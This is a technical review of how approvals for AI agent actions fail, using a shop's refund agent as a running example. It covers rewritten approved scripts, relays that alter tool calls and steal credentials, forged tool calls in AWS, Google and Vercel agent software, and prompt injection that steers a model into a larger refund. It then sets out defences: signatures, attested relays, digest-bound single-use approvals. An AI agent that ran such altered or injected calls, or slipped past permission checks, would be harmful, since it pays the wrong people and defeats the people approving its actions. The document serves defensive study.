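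Vendors don't file these flaws under one category, which may partly explain the piecemeal repairs. The standard catalogue of software weaknesses has a code for time-of-check to time-of-use errors, but vendors gave it to only four of the 17 cases, all among the five in which something changed. The CVE record for the edited Cursor entry classifies it as command injection.

### Approvals in agent frameworks

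A shop that wants a refund agent will probably build it on a framework, and frameworks often include an approval step. A weakness in that step can affect every product built on the framework.

**LangChain** pauses the agent, saves its state, and shows a reviewer the pending calls. In version 1.4.4, which Santos-Grueiro examined, it matches the reviewer's answers to the calls by position, so an approval page that sorts the calls differently could apply the approval for one refund to another.

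LangChain runs approved calls without checking whether the approval still holds. Santos-Grueiro tested this with five models that handled support tickets. After the model requested a change to a ticket, the test altered something the approval depended on. LangChain carried out all 28 affected ticket changes. The models couldn't react because none of them got a turn between the alteration and the execution.

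In another test, nobody interfered. Each model proposed two changes to a ticket at once, and the approver accepted both for version 7 of the ticket. The first change turned the ticket into version 8, but LangChain still made the second change with all five models.

Since version 1.4.6, LangChain has offered a mode that fixes the matching by giving each call its own identifier, which the reviewer's answer has to name. LangChain recommends this mode for new agents and plans to make it the default in its next major release, but the current default still matches answers to calls by order. The documentation doesn't describe a check in either mode on whether the facts behind a decision have changed.

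It does include two warnings about other ways for an answer to go astray:

- Developers can supply a rule that decides which calls need review, for example refunds above $100. LangChain applies the rule again when the agent resumes. If the result has changed and the call no longer needs review, the tool runs and LangChain ignores the reviewer's answer, even if it was a rejection.
- In the new mode, if a reviewer sends several answers together and one is invalid, the tools for the others may run while their requests still appear to be pending. Answering again runs them twice, which for a refund means paying twice.

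**OpenHands**, a framework for coding agents, has a simpler approval step. In version 1.47.0 of its development kit, one confirmation releases every pending action, and OpenHands runs them without checking the approval policy or any outside facts again. The sample program in OpenHands' current guide, *Security & Action Confirmation*, still asks one yes-or-no question about the whole batch, after printing the model's own summary of each action and the action's first 100 characters. The guide warns that tool calls made directly from a developer's code skip the confirmation.

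**OpenAI's Agents SDK** does more to protect the content of a call. Before running a tool, version 0.23.1 looks up an approval decision tied to the call's identifier and to a fingerprint, a short value computed from the call's arguments. The fingerprint shows if an argument, such as an amount, has changed, but it doesn't show whether the approval has been withdrawn.

The scope of a decision also depends on the developer's settings. OpenAI's JavaScript version stores "always approve" decisions in the saved run, so they still apply when the agent resumes. A single approval can also cover a series of on-screen actions, such as moving the pointer and clicking.

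According to the documentation that Santos-Grueiro reviewed, Claude Code rechecks where a path leads when it opens a file. This check addresses redirected links only for opening files, and it doesn't detect whether the user's permission has since changed. Santos-Grueiro found no public description of what a one-time approval is tied to in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

These checks are narrow partly because a framework has access to only some of the relevant information. It has the call itself, so it can easily compare arguments. But the withdrawal of an approval may be recorded in the shop's staff system and the current state of the order in its sales database, and only the shop knows which of those facts the employee relied on. A framework can reasonably leave checking them to the developer, but a developer who sees a built-in approval step may well assume that it is complete.

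The framework tests by Kodathala and colleagues suggest the same conclusion. They examined changes to the call itself, while Santos-Grueiro's LangChain tests kept the call the same and changed the circumstances.

### How common are these flaws?

The advisories are good evidence that the problem is real, because the vendors confirmed and fixed each case. It has appeared in three separately developed products, and in OpenClaw it recurred after fixes. Based on OpenClaw's version numbers, which begin with the year and month, seven of its 13 fixes date from February 2026, three from March and three from August.

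The problem is also older than AI agents. Santos-Grueiro cites a 2024 flaw in Jenkins, a tool for automating software builds. The flaw let Jenkins rerun an approved script after an administrator had withdrawn the approval.

These findings don't give a failure rate, because the review counts advisories and nobody knows how many approvals these products handled correctly in the same period. The count of known flaws is also incomplete. The 17 advisories don't include the later OpenClaw ones on parent links and on additional script runners, which describe much the same failures.

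OpenClaw's large share may mean that its approvals are unusually loose, or only that people have examined them more closely. One outside researcher, who goes by tdjackey, reported the rewritten script, the redirected link and the parent-link flaw. The review would include nothing from a product that nobody examines, or whose maker fixes flaws quietly, however bad its approvals were. It also excludes flaws that have not been fixed. Santos-Grueiro found further authorization problems during the work and reported them privately to the maintainers.

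There is even less evidence about real attacks. As of 4 August 2025, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had recorded no exploitation of either Cursor flaw. That was three days after the CVE records appeared and one day before Check Point published its demonstration, so it is weak evidence about what happened later.

Rashidi reports that entrants at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a hacking contest, demonstrated vulnerabilities in the agent products Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The organisers accepted only attacks that worked through ordinary use and crossed a security boundary, and they excluded modes in which the user had switched permissions off. However, the vulnerabilities were not necessarily failures of approval, and the contest entries were not attacks on real users.

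## Can an intermediary forge or rewrite an instruction on its way?

Yes, a relay can rewrite a tool call without breaking any encryption, because it handles the traffic between an agent and its model provider as readable text. In August 2026, two researchers also showed that agent software from AWS, Google and Vercel had run tools on instructions that didn't come from a model.

Encryption doesn't help because the agent's connection ends at the relay. The agent's check of the relay's certificate succeeds because this is the relay that the shop entered in the agent's settings. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the Response Path*, point out that the shop meant only to let the relay read the traffic, but also let the relay rewrite it.

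Relays can also form chains. In an example from Crosley (2026), *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, a developer buys access from a reseller, which uses an aggregator, which uses a larger relay. All three intermediaries can read and change everything, but the developer chose only the reseller.

Most agents can work this way. Luo and colleagues found 25 interactive agents or front ends among the 60 most-used applications on OpenRouter, a large commercial relay, and 23 of the 25 let users supply their own key or server address.

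### How many relays alter tool calls?

Liu and colleagues bought access to 28 relays from sellers on Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify-hosted shops, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. According to Crosley, they ran a coding agent through each relay in an isolated environment and executed every tool call the relay returned, while watching for suspicious network traffic and file changes. They counted a relay as injecting code only if it had changed a tool call into a command or software package that an attacker controlled. They also sent their own credentials through the relays to see whether anyone would use them.

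| Behaviour | Paid relays (28) | Free relays (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Put malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Did so only under certain conditions | 0 | 2 |
| Led to use of a planted AWS credential | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet | 0 | 1 |

Nine relays out of 428 is 2.1%. The figure for paid relays rests on one case out of 28, so even with a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 18%. The sample was not random, since most of the relays came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and the study left out enterprise and invitation-only services.

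The count is probably too low even for the relays that Liu and colleagues tested, because a relay that misbehaves only under certain conditions would have passed if the test didn't meet them. One relay behaved normally for the first 50 requests. Another altered calls only when the agent was running without confirmation prompts on a project written in Rust or Go.

An honest relay can also send its traffic on to a dishonest one. Liu and colleagues set up badly secured relays as decoys, and other people's agent traffic soon passed through them, including 440 Codex sessions. In 401 of those sessions, the agent ran tool calls without asking anyone.

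In a smaller study from November 2026, *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues found no malicious code. They tested 20 relays that sell access to GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, half of them below the official price. They sent each relay up to 50 harmless requests per model for code and setup instructions, and repeated nearly all the tests 11 to 18 days later. Automated filters searched 3,332 responses for suspicious packages, commands and web addresses, and reviewers judged every flagged item harmless.

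The two results are compatible. If 2.1% of all relays altered tool calls, a sample of 20 would contain no such relay about two times in three. Wu and colleagues also sampled a different market, since they required an English interface and payment by card or PayPal. Their requests were single questions with no credentials and no running tools, so they would not have triggered a relay that attacks only when an agent is running unattended.

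They did find that four relays in the first round returned tool calls even though the request had switched tools off. There were 30 such calls, 24 of them from one relay, and all named a dummy tool. The official services never did this, and no relay did it in the second round. A faulty format conversion could explain these calls just as well as deliberate tampering could.

Five relays also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens (the word fragments a model reads) than the official service did for the same request. Either the relays were adding hidden instructions to the request or their accounting was wrong. Hidden instructions would matter here because a relay that changes what the model reads can influence which refund the model writes.

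### Do agents execute the altered calls?

A permission prompt could still stop an altered call. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* describes a test of this with the coding agents Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode. The researchers recorded normal work on three real software bugs, then replayed the recorded model responses with one malicious tool call inserted at a random point. They wrote 400 such calls by hand, ranging from subtle bugs to credential theft, giving 1,200 runs per setting.

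The agents blocked none of the inserted calls in any setting. Even Claude Code's planning mode, which is supposed to be read-only, ran them. The read-only restriction is an instruction to the model, and the inserted calls didn't come from the model. Some of the other settings have a second model review each action, but the review requests went through the same relay.

Users would have had trouble noticing, because the share of tasks Claude Code completed fell by only 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points, depending on which model it used.

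The 0% figure applies to agents that mostly act without asking. The researchers left out Claude Code's default mode, in which a person confirms actions and might well refuse a strange download. They also used only three bugs and ran each combination once. But the result held across four separately built agents, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one product.

Two added defences helped somewhat. A list of permitted web domains and packages stopped 31% to 44% of the malicious calls. A reviewing model with its own direct connection to the provider stopped 39% to 64%, but 9% to 53% of what it blocked was harmless.

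These defences judge whether a call looks dangerous, and a $50 refund to the wrong account looks like any other refund. Luo and colleagues found the same problem with code. They had a relay make a plausible one-line change to a bug fix that reintroduced a security hole. The best of several detectors caught 30% of such changes on programming exercises and 9% on real bugs in Django, a web framework. To do better, the agent would have to know where the call came from.

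### Tool calls that no model wrote

An attacker doesn't always need to be between the agent and the provider. Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi presented a group of flaws called CoreBreak at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026 (The Hacker News, 2026). In each case, the software that runs the tools acted on correctly formatted data without checking that it matched anything the model had done.

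| Product | What an attacker needed | What the software accepted | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore harness | A login for the service | A tool call inside the user's own message | The service rejects such messages |
| Google Agent Development Kit (ADK), confirmations | A way to add events to the session history | A forged confirmation | Version 2.5.0 compares it with the original call |
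| Google ADK, resumable mode | A way to submit messages containing tool calls | A tool call inside a user's message | Version 2.5.0 rejects it |
| Vercel's harnesses for Codex and OpenCode | Malicious code already running in the agent's Linux sandbox | A request from any program with an approved file path in its command line | Versions 1.0.29 and 1.0.28 require a matching model event |

**AWS** had the simplest flaw. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026), a logged-in user could put a tool call into the latest message of a request, and the agent's loop could run the named tool without consulting the model. If the shop's refund agent had run on this service, anyone with a login could have chosen the refund tool and filled in the amount. The flaw gave access only to tools the agent already had, so an agent that could only look up orders could not have paid anyone. AWS fixed the service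 by 31 July 2026, and customers didn't have to do anything.

Google's ADK lets a developer mark a tool as needing confirmation, then holds the call until a person agrees. The first flaw was in how ADK verified that approval. *CVE-2026-18236* (2026), a catalogue entry from the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, lists three things ADK failed to check: whether the tool belonged to this agent, whether it needed confirmation, and whether the confirmed arguments matched the original call. Anyone who could write to the session history could therefore forge the employee's approval. The second flaw affected only resumable mode, which is off by default.

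Vercel's flaw was harder to exploit, because the attacker's code had to be running inside the sandbox already, for example in a malicious software library. From there it could call tools on the host computer, such as password lookups. The old check was based on which program appeared to be making the call. The fix, as Debian's *CVE-2026-64650* describes it for the Codex harness, requires a short-lived, single-use authorization that matches the tool name and input in an event from the model.

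The Hacker News found that Strands, AWS's open-source agent kit, still had a similar shortcut on 5 August 2026. If the latest message contains a tool call, Strands runs the tool without calling the model. In April, a contributor proposed removing the shortcut, but the project closed the proposal in June without adopting it. AWS instead published a warning that developers should build the message history from their own application, not from input that a caller can influence.

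That choice is defensible because the shortcut is harmless in an application that never lets outsiders submit or edit structured messages. But it leaves every developer to get this right, and AWS had got it wrong in its own service.

The advisories don't address whether anyone exploited these flaws before the fixes.

### Responses signed by the provider

Email has a similar problem because a message passes through several servers. A sending server can therefore attach a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. Luo and colleagues apply this idea to tool calls in a scheme called sign-c, which adds a signing program on the provider's side and a small checking program next to the agent.

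1. The checking program signs the agent's request, and the provider's side verifies it. A relay can't alter the question unnoticed.
2. The model answers, and the signing program signs a short record of the answer.
3. The checking program computes the same record from what it received. It passes the tool call to the agent only if the record and the signature match.

The signed record is

b = ⟨s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c))⟩.

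Here, s identifies the session, t is the turn number, q is the request, and c is the part of the response that determines what the agent does. The function κ rewrites its input in one fixed form, and H turns the result into a short fingerprint. If a relay changes $50 to $450, the last fingerprint no longer matches. If it resends yesterday's refund call, the session or turn is wrong.

The signature covers a fixed form because honest relays often reorder fields or change spacing, and a signature over the exact bytes would reject their traffic too. So κ keeps only the tool calls, with their identifiers, names and arguments in order, and the stated reason the model stopped.

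A relay could also delete the signature and make it look as if the provider never signs. To prevent this, the checking program needs a record that the provider signs, along with the provider's public key, in advance from a source the relay doesn't control. It then treats a missing signature as a failure. The relay can still block delivery, but the user will notice that.

In tests, sign-c rejected every altered response and none of 694 ordinary ones. Some of the ordinary responses had reordered fields or changed spacing, but none were streams that a relay had reassembled or answers it had converted from one provider's format to another's. Legitimate relays may do both, so sign-c could wrongly reject some responses in wider use. It added about 3 milliseconds to model calls that typically took 18 seconds.

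The larger obstacle is that providers would have to adopt signing. Luo and colleagues ran the signing program themselves, and Liu and colleagues found no major provider that signs its tool calls. The closest thing in use covers only Claude's reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Anthropic signs those blocks of text so that its own service can recognise them when a client sends them back. OpenAI checks the structure of tool calls and AWS Bedrock logs them, but neither signs them. A shop can't use any of these measures to check the amount of a refund.

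### Relays in attested hardware

AEGIS, a relay by Xie and colleagues, doesn't need the provider's help. It handles readable text only inside an enclave, an isolated part of a computer that the computer's operator can't read or change.

The agent's side still has to check which program is running there. The hardware platform computes a fingerprint of the program and issues a signed statement containing it, a process called *attestation*. A small program next to the agent compares the fingerprint with the expected one and sends nothing until they match. The expected fingerprint comes from published source code, which the user can read and rebuild. The operator also has to record this fingerprint in a public log, which makes it hard to give one customer a different version of the program without being noticed.

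The program in the enclave only forwards requests to a fixed set of provider addresses and passes the answers back byte for byte. Logins, billing and the choice of account stay outside the enclave, which keeps the code that users have to trust to 851 lines. To test whether that is short enough to inspect, Xie and colleagues planted ten flaws in it. Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight.

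AEGIS blocked all four kinds of attack Liu and colleagues described, including theft of passwords from the traffic. A signature alone can't prevent that theft, though sign-c has an optional encryption layer that would. The delay was about 6 milliseconds for a small request and 183 milliseconds for a 4-megabyte one.

The operator still learns the size and timing of messages, from which an observer can sometimes reconstruct text. The prototype covers only one relay, so each additional relay in a chain would need its own enclave. The arrangement also depends on the hardware, which has weaknesses.

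With AEGIS, the agent can use attestation to verify that a particular program carried the provider's answer unchanged over this connection, but it gets no proof that it could later show to the executor. A signature stays with the tool call, so an executor could in principle check it too, even if the agent runtime had since been compromised. In the AWS case, a signature check by the software running the tools would also have exposed the forged call. An attested relay would not have helped, because the call never came through a relay.

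### A valid signature on the wrong refund

Suppose the provider signs every response and the relay runs in an enclave. The employee types "fine, refund her", meaning the $50. The customer's last message contains hidden instructions, which the model follows by writing a call to refund $450. The provider signs the call, the relay delivers it intact, and every check succeeds. The signature correctly shows that the model wrote $450, but nobody approved that amount.

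If the executor compares each refund with an approval for that exact refund, it will stop the $450 refund whether the model or the relay changed the amount. The signature then adds little beyond helping an investigator find out which of them changed it.

Signatures are more useful for actions allowed by a general rule. If the shop lets its agent pay anything under $500 without asking, a relay can raise a $50 payment to $450 and still satisfy the rule. There is no individual approval to compare the payment with, so checking where the call came from may be the only check that catches the change.

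## How can an approval be tied to one exact action?

When an action is approved, a trusted component can write out the whole action in a fixed form and compute a digest, or fingerprint, of it. The executor then computes a digest of the action it is about to carry out, and refuses to proceed if the two digests differ. Banks tied approvals to exact payments before AI agents existed, because criminals had learned to misuse genuine logins.

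### Transfers from infected computers

In 2012, the security companies McAfee and Guardian Analytics described a wave of thefts from high-balance bank accounts, which they called "High Roller". The thieves infected customers' computers with versions of the malicious programs ZeuS and SpyEye. According to Krebs on Security (2012), as soon as a customer logged in, the malware could start a transfer to an account the thieves had arranged in advance. It got past hardware tokens, one-time codes and even smartcard readers.

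A plain one-time code shows the customer is present, but it doesn't include the amount or recipient of a transfer. If the customer types the code into a page on an infected computer, malware can use it to approve a different transfer. Some banking malware also changed the balance shown on the page so the customer wouldn't notice the missing money.

The EU's cybersecurity agency said banks should assume their customers' PCs are infected (ENISA, 2012). It advised them to check the value and destination of certain transfers with the customer over a separate channel, such as a phone call or a card reader with its own screen.

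EU law requires something close to this for many online payments. Article 5 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) calls it *dynamic linking*. The payer must be aware of the amount and the payee. The authentication code the bank accepts must be specific to the amount and payee the payer originally agreed to, and any change to either must invalidate it. Article 4 adds that a bank may accept each code only once and that the code must be impossible to forge.

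The regulation allows one-time passwords, digital signatures and other cryptographic methods, without prescribing a particular technology. It lets banks skip the procedure in some cases, including remote payments of up to €30 (within a running limit) and payments to recipients on a list the payer has already approved.

There is some evidence that the wider rules work. The European Banking Authority's *EBA E-mail alert* (2025) announced a joint report with the European Central Bank, which found that strong customer authentication had helped reduce fraud. That requirement covers a second login factor as well as dynamic linking, so the finding doesn't show how much the linking contributed. Total losses still rose to €4.2 billion in 2024, driven by scams in which criminals persuade customers to send the money themselves (MLex's *EU banks should bolster customer protection as fraud shifts, report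 says* (2025)). Dynamic linking doesn't stop these scams, because the customer approves the payment to the criminal's account and the code matches it.

### Preview and commit

SecureClaw, the design by Ma and Schmid, applies the same idea to any action an agent can take. It splits each action into a preview, in which the policy engine judges the complete request, and a commit, in which the executor carries it out. The $50 refund would go through these steps:

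1. The runtime proposes a refund and supplies the order, the card and the amount.
2. A trusted gateway adds the details that a hostile runtime might lie about, such as the caller and the session. It also adds any other context that affects the outcome.
3. The gateway writes all of this as a *canonical request*, which means that the same action always produces the same text, and computes the digest.
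4. The policy engine checks the request. If it agrees, it issues an approval that contains the digest, a timestamp and an identifier for this one action.
5. The runtime passes the request and the approval to the executor.
6. The executor computes the digest again, makes its other checks, and either pays or refuses.

The digest is

h = HMAC-SHA256(k, Canon(ρ)), where ρ = (intent, caller, session, inputs, ctx).

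Here, ρ is the request. The *intent* is the kind of action, the *inputs* are the tool's arguments, and *ctx* is the remaining context, including the recipient and the versions of any records involved. Canon turns the request into its fixed text. HMAC-SHA256 is a standard function that combines a text with a secret key k to give a 256-bit number, the digest. Changing one character of the text gives a completely different digest. Only trusted components have the key, so the runtime can't compute a digest for a request it has altered.

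The policy engine authenticates the approval with a different key. Before acting, the executor checks that the approval is authentic and recent, that it belongs to this action and this digest, that the decision was "allow", and that the action's identifier has not been used before. If the action needs a person's confirmation, the executor also checks for a confirmation tied to the same digest. It then makes any checks that the particular service needs, and acts only if every check passes.

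Suppose the runtime changes a refund from $50 to $480 after the employee has confirmed it. Checking the policy again would not catch the change, because $480 is under the $500 limit. But changing the amount also changes the request's digest, so the executor refuses the refund. In a payment test by Ma and Schmid, the executor refused a payment that had grown from $100 to $10,000 after approval, but the payment went through when the check was switched off.

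A smarter attacker would request a new preview for a $480 refund instead of changing the old request. The policy engine would approve it, and the new digest would match. The refund would still fail because the employee confirmed only the digest for $50.

That last obstacle is gone if the agent may refund anything under $500 without asking. Binding guarantees that the executor carries out what a person or system approved, but it can't make a broad approval more specific.

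### What the digest has to cover

Anything that the digest leaves out, a hostile component on the path can change. For the refund, the important details are these:

| Detail in the approval | Misuse it prevents |
|---|---|
| Recipient | The $50 goes to another card |
| Amount and currency | $50 becomes $480, or 50 dollars becomes 50 pounds |
| Tool and function | Approval of a refund releases some other kind of payment |
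| Order and its version number | The refund applies to another order, or to one that has changed |
| Caller and session | Another agent or conversation uses the approval |
| Executor | An approval meant for the payment service works somewhere else |
| Expiry time | Someone finds an old approval and uses it months later |
| One-time number | The shop pays twice |

An approval also needs to specify which executor may act on it, a detail that is easy to forget. Das's September draft tests for this by presenting an approval meant for a tool dispatcher to a component that runs shell commands, which must refuse it. Without that check, an agent whose payment is blocked by one executor could present the same approval to another with weaker checks.

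An approval needs a one-time number even if it has an expiry time, because a program can send the same approval ten times in a second. The expiry time lets the executor delete each number once its approval has expired, instead of storing every number it has ever received.

Das lists 30 fields that an approval could be bound to, including the model's identity, the purpose and the legal jurisdiction, but not every action needs them all. Each extra field adds a way for a harmless change to void a good approval. If the digest includes the model version, much as Nelson proposes, a routine update on Saturday voids the approval of every refund waiting for Monday's batch. The model version adds very little for a refund that an employee has already checked in full. It matters more for a standing permission, where the model still has to choose the amount.

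### Why a copied approval should be useless

An approval has to pass through untrusted components, and copies may end up in logs or saved sessions. If the approval covers one exact refund, a thief who copies it can't redirect the money but could still trigger the refund while the shop is holding it back. The danger is greater when the approval leaves something open, such as which order to refund.

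Das therefore also requires whoever presents an approval to prove that they have the secret key of the holder it names. The proof must answer a fresh challenge from the executor, so an old proof can't be reused. The key is never sent with the approval. AID-Guard, by Tong and colleagues, has a similar step, in which the holder signs the exact request together with a challenge and the identity of the intended recipient.

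Wu and colleagues separate the record of a decision from the permission to act on it. The record contains the policy engine's decision and the reasons for it, but doesn't authorize anything by itself, so auditors can share it safely. The system then issues a separate grant, which changes from "issued" to "consumed" when the executor uses it.

A second proof doesn't help if the thief controls the runtime and the runtime holds the key. Das recommends keeping the key in hardware from which it can't be exported, so the thief can't take it. But a thief who controls the runtime may still be able to use the hardware to sign. In that case, the shop has to rely on the digest, the single-use rule and the employee's confirmation.

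In the Biometric Update article *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, product manager Vivek Vuppala points out that a confirmation means nothing if the agent can click the approve button itself. For riskier requests, Vuppala recommends requiring something the agent can't produce, such as a tap on a passkey.

### When two different actions get the same digest

Ma and Schmid prove that an attacker who controls the runtime has almost no chance of getting an unapproved request past the executor. The proof assumes, among other things, that the gateway and the executor write requests in exactly the same way, and that requests with the same text always have the same effect. Programmers can break that assumption without noticing.

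The simplest mistake is to join fields without marking where each one ends. A refund of $350 on order 12 and a refund of $50 on order 123 both become "12350". Their digests are identical, so an approval for one also works for the other.

Two components can also interpret the same unaltered request differently. A request might contain the amount twice, first as 50 and then as 480. Some programs keep the first value and others keep the last, so the gateway could show the employee $50 while the payment service pays $480. A missing field can cause the same problem. If a request doesn't specify a currency, the gateway might treat the amount as dollars while the payment service treats it as the customer's local currency.

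A safe canonical form rejects duplicate and unknown fields and writes out every default. The digest should also cover the request that the payment service will receive. If a tool server converts dollars to cents after the last check, a mistake in the conversion will go through with a valid approval.

Some omissions are harder to spot because the missing detail is in another record, such as in a refund "to the card on file". Ma and Schmid propose including the version number of any record that can change, so that a new card produces a new digest.

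Some hardware tokens accept only digits, but international bank account numbers (IBANs) also contain letters. In the European Banking Authority's *Definition of payee for dynamic linking*, someone asked whether a code could cover just the digits. The authority answered that a code may include a meaningful part of the account number, or even none of it, as long as the bank still meets all the requirements of Article 5. A bank that leaves out any of the account number therefore needs another way to make sure that a change of payee voids the code. It could, for example, keep the full payee in its own records next to the code.

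For a batch of payments, the regulation requires the code to be specific to the total amount and the specified payees, but it doesn't explicitly require the code to cover how much each payee gets. If the shop's Monday batch contains $50 for one customer and $480 for another, someone could swap the two amounts without changing the total or the list of payees. The code wouldn't have to detect the swap, though the bank might, because the regulation separately requires banks to protect the integrity of payment details. Tong and colleagues' AID-Guard either splits such a batch into separate transactions, each with its own authorization, or rejects it.

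The shop can avoid much of this by not sending the details along the path. In Vuppala's example, an employee asks an agent for access to a dashboard. After approval, a separate service reads the account, the dashboard and the access level from the approved record and ignores any details the agent sends. A refund could work the same way. The runtime would send the executor only an approval number, such as 8841, and the executor would look up the amount and the card. A hostile runtime could still choose which approved refund to request, but it couldn't change the amount or the card.

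Having the executor look up each approval in a trusted database seems preferable where the executor and the approval service belong to the same organisation, but the executor needs a working connection to that database. A signed approval containing a digest of the action can be used between organisations that don't share a database, though the executor still needs its own record of used approvals.

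### Paying once when the reply gets lost

To enforce single use, the executor keeps a list of used approvals and refuses any that are on it. It must check the list and add the new entry in one indivisible step. Otherwise, two copies of an approval that arrive together could both pass the check before either is recorded.

Wu and colleagues tested their version of this with 32 simultaneous attempts to use one grant, and exactly one attempt succeeded in each of 100 runs. Das got the same result with 100 attempts spread over 16 workers. These tests used lists in the memory of a single program. A shop with executors in several data centres would need all of them to agree on one list. That is considerably harder, and Das's program doesn't attempt it.

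If the executor marks the approval as used and then crashes before paying, the customer may get nothing. If it pays first and crashes before marking the approval, it may pay again after restarting. Das's program marks the approval first, and Das acknowledges that a crash at that point leaves the outcome unclear. Marking first is probably better for refunds, because customers are more likely to report a missing $50 than an extra $50.

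The most common difficulty is a lost reply, which can lead to a second payment. Many payment services handle this with an *idempotency key*, a label that the sender attaches to a request. If the same request arrives again with the same label, the service returns the first result instead of paying again. Vuppala describes the equivalent for access requests, where an identical retry returns the original tracking number and doesn't create a second request.

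Idempotency keys don't prevent double payment when the system replaces the approval for a payment that was only delayed. The replacement has a new key, so the payment service treats it as an unrelated order and pays again.

AID-Guard prevents this by making both attempts share one reservation:

1. Before the system issues permission to pay, it reserves the single use that the approval allows.
2. At the moment of payment, it checks that the request is still exactly the approved one and marks the permission as claimed.
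3. If the payment service confirms the payment, the system records the result and closes the reservation.
4. If no reply comes, the reservation stays occupied. The system asks the payment service what happened, and nobody can issue a replacement in the meantime.
5. If there is certified evidence that no payment took place, the system first blocks the original order from ever being delivered. Only then does it free the reservation or allow one replacement.

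The block in the last step is necessary because, even if no payment has taken place yet, the original order may still be waiting in a queue and could go through later.

Tong and colleagues tried this with two real services, the payment company Stripe and the email service Resend. They ran 40 sequences in which they shut down a first attempt and then started its replacement, 30 races between confirming and cancelling a Stripe payment, and 10 recoveries from a crash. None of the 80 runs produced a duplicate. This shows that the design copes with the failures they thought to create, but a rare failure could easily not occur in 80 runs.

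The method also depends on the outside service, which must either complete and record the payment in one indivisible step or reliably return the original result when it gets the same request again. If a service does neither, AID-Guard won't automatically retry or replace an unanswered request. The refund stays marked as uncertain, and someone has to find out what happened. The customer may wait longer for the $50, but this avoids the shop paying it twice.

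### Das's two drafts

Of the designs discussed here, those by Das are the most explicit about distrusting the path. In the August 2026 draft, *Execution Finality for Agentic AI*, Das proposes four mechanisms:

- **Two separate bindings.** One protected component records the purpose, source and permitted scope of a request when it first comes in. A second, independent component checks the finished action against that record before execution.
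- **Evidence that interlocks.** Each component's record contains a cryptographic reference to the other's, and neither is enough to authorize anything alone.
- **Authority that isn't a bearer token.** A copy of the final permission is useless without the matching action, the right executor and current state.
- **Reconstruction at the end.** The executor works out for itself what the pending action is, from the data it is about to send, and compares that with the evidence. It doesn't accept a description from upstream.

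The last two closely resemble what Ma and Schmid's executor does. The first two go further, because an attacker who takes over one of the protected components can't both invent the evidence and approve the action. They also require a shop to build and maintain another trusted component with its own keys.

The August draft understates the remaining risk, because a single compromised executor with a payment key can misuse that key. The draft lists the remaining dangers as routes that bypass the check and the simultaneous compromise of every protected component and every executor. The September draft, *Computation Is Not Authority*, comes closer to recognizing the risk from a single executor when it states that earlier checks can't make up for an executor that acts without checking.

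Both drafts are one person's proposals, and neither is endorsed by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the IETF, and a draft lapses after six months unless someone renews or replaces it. The September draft lists six international patent applications on related ideas but no licensing terms, so a company that wanted to build the design wouldn't know what it might owe.

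The September draft comes with a working program, whose test case is a $50 refund under a $500 limit. The program passed all 58 tests. In one group, Das obtained an approval, changed one detail of the action at a time (the destination, the tool, the arguments and so on) and confirmed that the executor refused the changed action. Because Das wrote the design, the program and the tests, the results show that the idea is coherent and that the program does what Das intended, but not how well it would resist someone else's attempts to break it.

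The draft's subtitle also calls the protection "hardware-enforced", but the program is ordinary Python. The components that are meant to be separate all run together in normal software, and the check on whether they are running genuine code is a yes-or-no value that the tests supply. Das acknowledges that the program demonstrates the protocol but not physical isolation.

### Which standards can carry such an approval?

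No single standard covers everything above, but several cover parts of it. Most build on OAuth, a framework that many web services use to let other programs act on a user's account.

An ordinary OAuth token often grants a broad permission, such as access to payments. *Rich Authorization Requests*, which the IETF published in 2023, lets a program request permission for a specific action instead. One of the specification's examples is a payment of €123.50 to a named merchant. A shop could likewise specify the order, card and amount for its refund. *Token Exchange*, an older OAuth standard, lets a token record both the user and the agent acting for that user, so the executor can tell them apart. Vuppala recommends using the two standards together, but notes that neither standard determines what a user may delegate. The receiving system still has to enforce the limits. If the payment service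 accepts any valid token without reading the details, a token for $50 could be used to pay $480.

A rich authorization request doesn't make the resulting token single-use or tie it to a holder. Another OAuth extension, DPoP, adds proof that the sender has a particular key. That proof covers the request's web address and HTTP method but not its body, which usually contains the amount, so the executor has to compare the amount with the token separately.

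GNAP, a newer IETF protocol for granting access, has supported permissions for individual requests from the outset. Das considers a GNAP token for a single operation compatible with the September draft, provided that the grant rests on verified records rather than the requesting program's own claims and that the executor checks the grant independently.

The IETF's OAuth working group has developed *transaction tokens* in a series of drafts. When a request enters an organisation's systems, a trusted service issues a short-lived signed token with the user's identity and details of the request. Each internal service passes the token on, and a compromised service along the way can't change those details without breaking the signature. These tokens would suit the path between the shop's runtime and its executor. However, the drafts limit replay mainly by keeping the token's lifetime short, so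 the executor would still need its own list of used approvals.

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, which covers purchases made by AI agents, in September 2025. It uses signed *mandates*, which are digital statements of what a user has agreed to buy. In the announced version, a user who is present signs a *cart mandate* for exact items at an exact price, much as the EU's banking rule ties a code to an amount and a payee. A user who wants the agent to buy something later signs an *intent mandate*, which sets conditions such as the kind of product and a price limit, and the agent then chooses the purchase. A merchant or bank can check that the purchase meets the conditions, but, as with the shop's $500 rule, a subverted agent can still pick the worst purchase the conditions allow.

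## How can an approval that is no longer valid be caught?

If an employee approves a refund on Friday and a manager withdraws the approval on Saturday, the digest still matches on Monday. Adding the order's version number to the digest would catch some changed facts, such as the customer's bank reversing the charge, if the shop recorded the reversal on the order, but it would still miss the withdrawal.

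An expiry time doesn't catch an approval that was withdrawn early. An approval set to expire after Monday will still pass an expiry check on Monday, even if a manager withdrew it on Saturday.

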